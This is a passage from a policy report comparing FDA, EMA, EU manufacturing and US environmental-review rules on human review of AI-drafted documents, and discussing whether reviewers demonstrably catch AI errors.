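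The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance on AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It recommends seven steps, from defining the question the AI should answer to deciding whether the model is adequate for that job. It also recommends matching the amount of testing and oversight to the risk.

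The draft excludes AI used for "drafting/writing a regulatory submission", but only if that use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. This condition could matter a great deal for a tool like AutoIND, which made mistakes when summarising toxicology studies. A tool that only rewords a paragraph should be exempt, but one that selects or interprets toxicology results might not be. The FDA encourages companies to ask early if they are unsure.

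The guidance would not be binding even in its final form, and FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes it as a draft. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that turnover among senior officials has made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. Anyone searching for a final version may need to use a different term, because the agency now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" under a presidential order, as its main page on the technology explains (FDA, 2026).

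The European Medicines Agency (EMA) addresses AI drafts more directly in its 2024 reflection paper, which isn't binding either. The agency expects close human supervision when companies use AI to draft, translate or review product information, such as the leaflet in a medicine's box. Because language models can produce plausible text that is wrong or incomplete, the agency says companies should have a quality review that ensures the text is factually correct before they submit it. The paper doesn't explain how a company should show that its reviewers can meet this demanding goal.

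IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to drug firms, notes that the FDA and EMA issued joint principles for good AI practice in January 2026. One is to assess the whole system, including how people and AI interact. A company could satisfy this by testing its reviewers along with its software, though the principles don't require it to. More guidance is likely in Europe. The proposed Biotech Act would legally require the EMA to develop AI guidance, including on the procedures for authorising medicines, according to EMA (2026).

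### The draft rules for medicine factories

The draft Annex 22 would add AI to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice. It covers medicine factories, not regulatory submissions, but it has some of the most specific requirements for human-in-the-loop review.

The draft, published in July 2025, bars generative AI from critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other uses, according to Pharma Now's summary, a qualified person must always review the output and be accountable for it. This could apply to an AI-drafted training document, for example.

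For critical uses, the draft allows only models that don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input. Unlike the other rules, it also requires a manufacturer that tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision to monitor that person's training and performance, as it would for any manual task. The manufacturer must also keep records and may need to have someone check every output. A reporting team could meet a similar condition by planting errors in drafts and measuring how many its reviewers catch.

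This text may change. The EMA received about 1,300 comments on the draft and in February expected a final version by the end of 2026. It held a workshop in the summer and is reconsidering the ban on generative AI, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. Pharmaceutical Online still described the text as a draft on 17 November, in the headline *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026). For now, factories have to rely on the general rules for computerised systems, which regulators last substantially updated in 2011, according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

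Even if the ban were lifted, manufacturers might still be unable to use language models for critical tasks. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, notes that a manufacturer would have to prove that its test data were independent of the model's training data, but outsiders don't know what language models were trained on. A manufacturer might meet this requirement by testing the model on its own unpublished records, but it would still have to meet the draft's other requirements, such as explaining the model's outputs.

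### Environmental reviews in the United States

Since 2023, the National Environmental Policy Act has allowed developers to draft environmental impact statements, but the lead agency must evaluate each draft independently and take responsibility for its contents. If a developer's consultant uses AI, the agency's reviewers therefore have to check the AI's work, and they may not know which passages need closer checking.

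The Department of the Interior's Order 3444 on AI, issued on 17 September 2025, requires a "human-in-the-loop" and directs staff to retain "oversight and accountability", according to Beveridge & Diamond. The department's chief AI officer set out detailed rules in February 2026 in *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (McMaster, 2026). Staff and contractors must have a person review all generative AI output that goes into official documents. The documents should also disclose the use of AI, and the public may be able to request the prompts under freedom of information law.

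The policy is less strict about the reviewer's ability. It "highly" encourages training but doesn't require it, and it treats drafting reports as a generally routine, low-risk use. To catch false output, it suggests asking the model for its references and checking answers against independent sources. Checking independent sources is much better, since a model can also invent references. The policy proposes exploring rewards for "responsible risk acceptance" but not for finding errors.

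McMaster commits the department to periodic assessments based on user feedback, performance metrics and incident reviews. The metrics could include the share of errors that reviewers miss, but the policy doesn't name any. User feedback probably wouldn't reveal that share, because reviewers can't report errors they didn't notice.

Federal policy is stricter about "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use and train their operators. An agency could argue that a drafting tool doesn't qualify because an official makes the decision, but that argument is weaker if the official reads only the AI's summary.

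Courts also check whether the agency took a "hard look" at the environmental consequences. In *Using AI in NEPA Review*, Saren (2025) warns that AI-assisted statements without a traceable rationale may be especially vulnerable in court. Saren also expects closer scrutiny because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the doctrine under which judges deferred to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

That ruling was about interpreting laws, not about facts. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the content of environmental reviews, and said that a flaw in a review doesn't necessarily invalidate the project's approval. A court might therefore overlook one false citation, but a false figure that was central to the decision would be more serious. This is a prediction, because there is no settled case law on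 AI drafts.

Saren proposes that courts assess the technical reliability of AI output with the *Daubert* test, which US judges use for expert evidence. One factor in the test is the method's known or potential error rate. If courts applied that factor to the whole drafting process, an agency would have a reason to measure how many errors remained after review. At present, an agency can defend a statement by documenting that a review took place.

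### Which rules require evidence that review works

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Must a person be present? | Must they be competent? | Must anyone show that they catch errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU sustainability reporting directive | In force, with national changes due by March 2027 | An outside assurer, yes; an internal reviewer, no | The assurer, yes | No |
| ISSA 5000 | Final, for periods beginning from 15 December 2026 | The assurer, yes | The assurer, yes | No |
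| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, but report drafting is almost certainly not covered | Yes | Yes | Oversight must be effective, but there is no required catch rate |
| FDA guidance | Non-binding draft | Depends on the risk; most drafting is excluded | No specific rule for reviewers of drafts | No |
| EMA reflection paper | Final and non-binding | Yes | Not specified | No, though the text must be correct |
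| Annex 22 | Draft under revision | Yes | Yes | Partly, through monitoring in some critical uses |
| Interior Department policy | In force | Yes | Training encouraged | No |

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a US researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. Second, by assuming that they can, the policies legitimise the use of faulty algorithms. An agency can adopt a system it would otherwise have had to reject, and then blame the reviewer for missing its mistakes.

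In reporting, the argument would apply to a company that knows its AI system often confuses German emissions with those of the whole group, but uses it anyway because an employee checks every figure. If that employee catches 31% of such errors, as participants did in the emissions experiment, most of the errors end up in the report. The company can still describe its process as human-reviewed, which may reassure directors and investors more than it should.

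The policies Green studied mostly concern decisions about people, such as whether to detain a defendant, where the overseer often can't know the right answer. Checking a figure against a bill is easier, so his objection is weaker for simple data extraction than for misapplied rules and omissions. His objection also doesn't show that removing the reviewer would help, since a poor check still catches some errors.

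Green would still have people oversee algorithms, but he wants agencies to first justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve these justifications before the agency adopted the system. A private company is unlikely to seek public approval for its reporting software, but it could give its board and its assurer the same evidence.

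There is still a good case for keeping a named person responsible. Unlike an AI system, a person can lose their job, pay damages or explain to a regulator why they chose a column. They can also be asked what they checked, which gives them a reason to demand more time or a better tool. Accountability may also improve the checking, as it may have for the death certificate coders who knew that someone would review their work.

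The person named needs enough authority to reject a draft. A junior preparer who gets 1,000 figures the evening before the deadline can sign a form but can't realistically do that. Naming a finance director or board member makes more sense, because they can delay publication, pay for a second reviewer or stop using a system that makes too many errors. They also need to know where the company uses AI, and the FRC's survey suggests that senior staff may not.

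In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to certify that they have evaluated how well its disclosure controls work. A similar rule for AI-assisted sustainability reports could require a named director to state how the company tested its reviewers and what share of errors they missed. This would cost more than requiring only a signature, and companies would need a common testing method, because a company that tested with easy errors could otherwise look better than one that used realistic errors.
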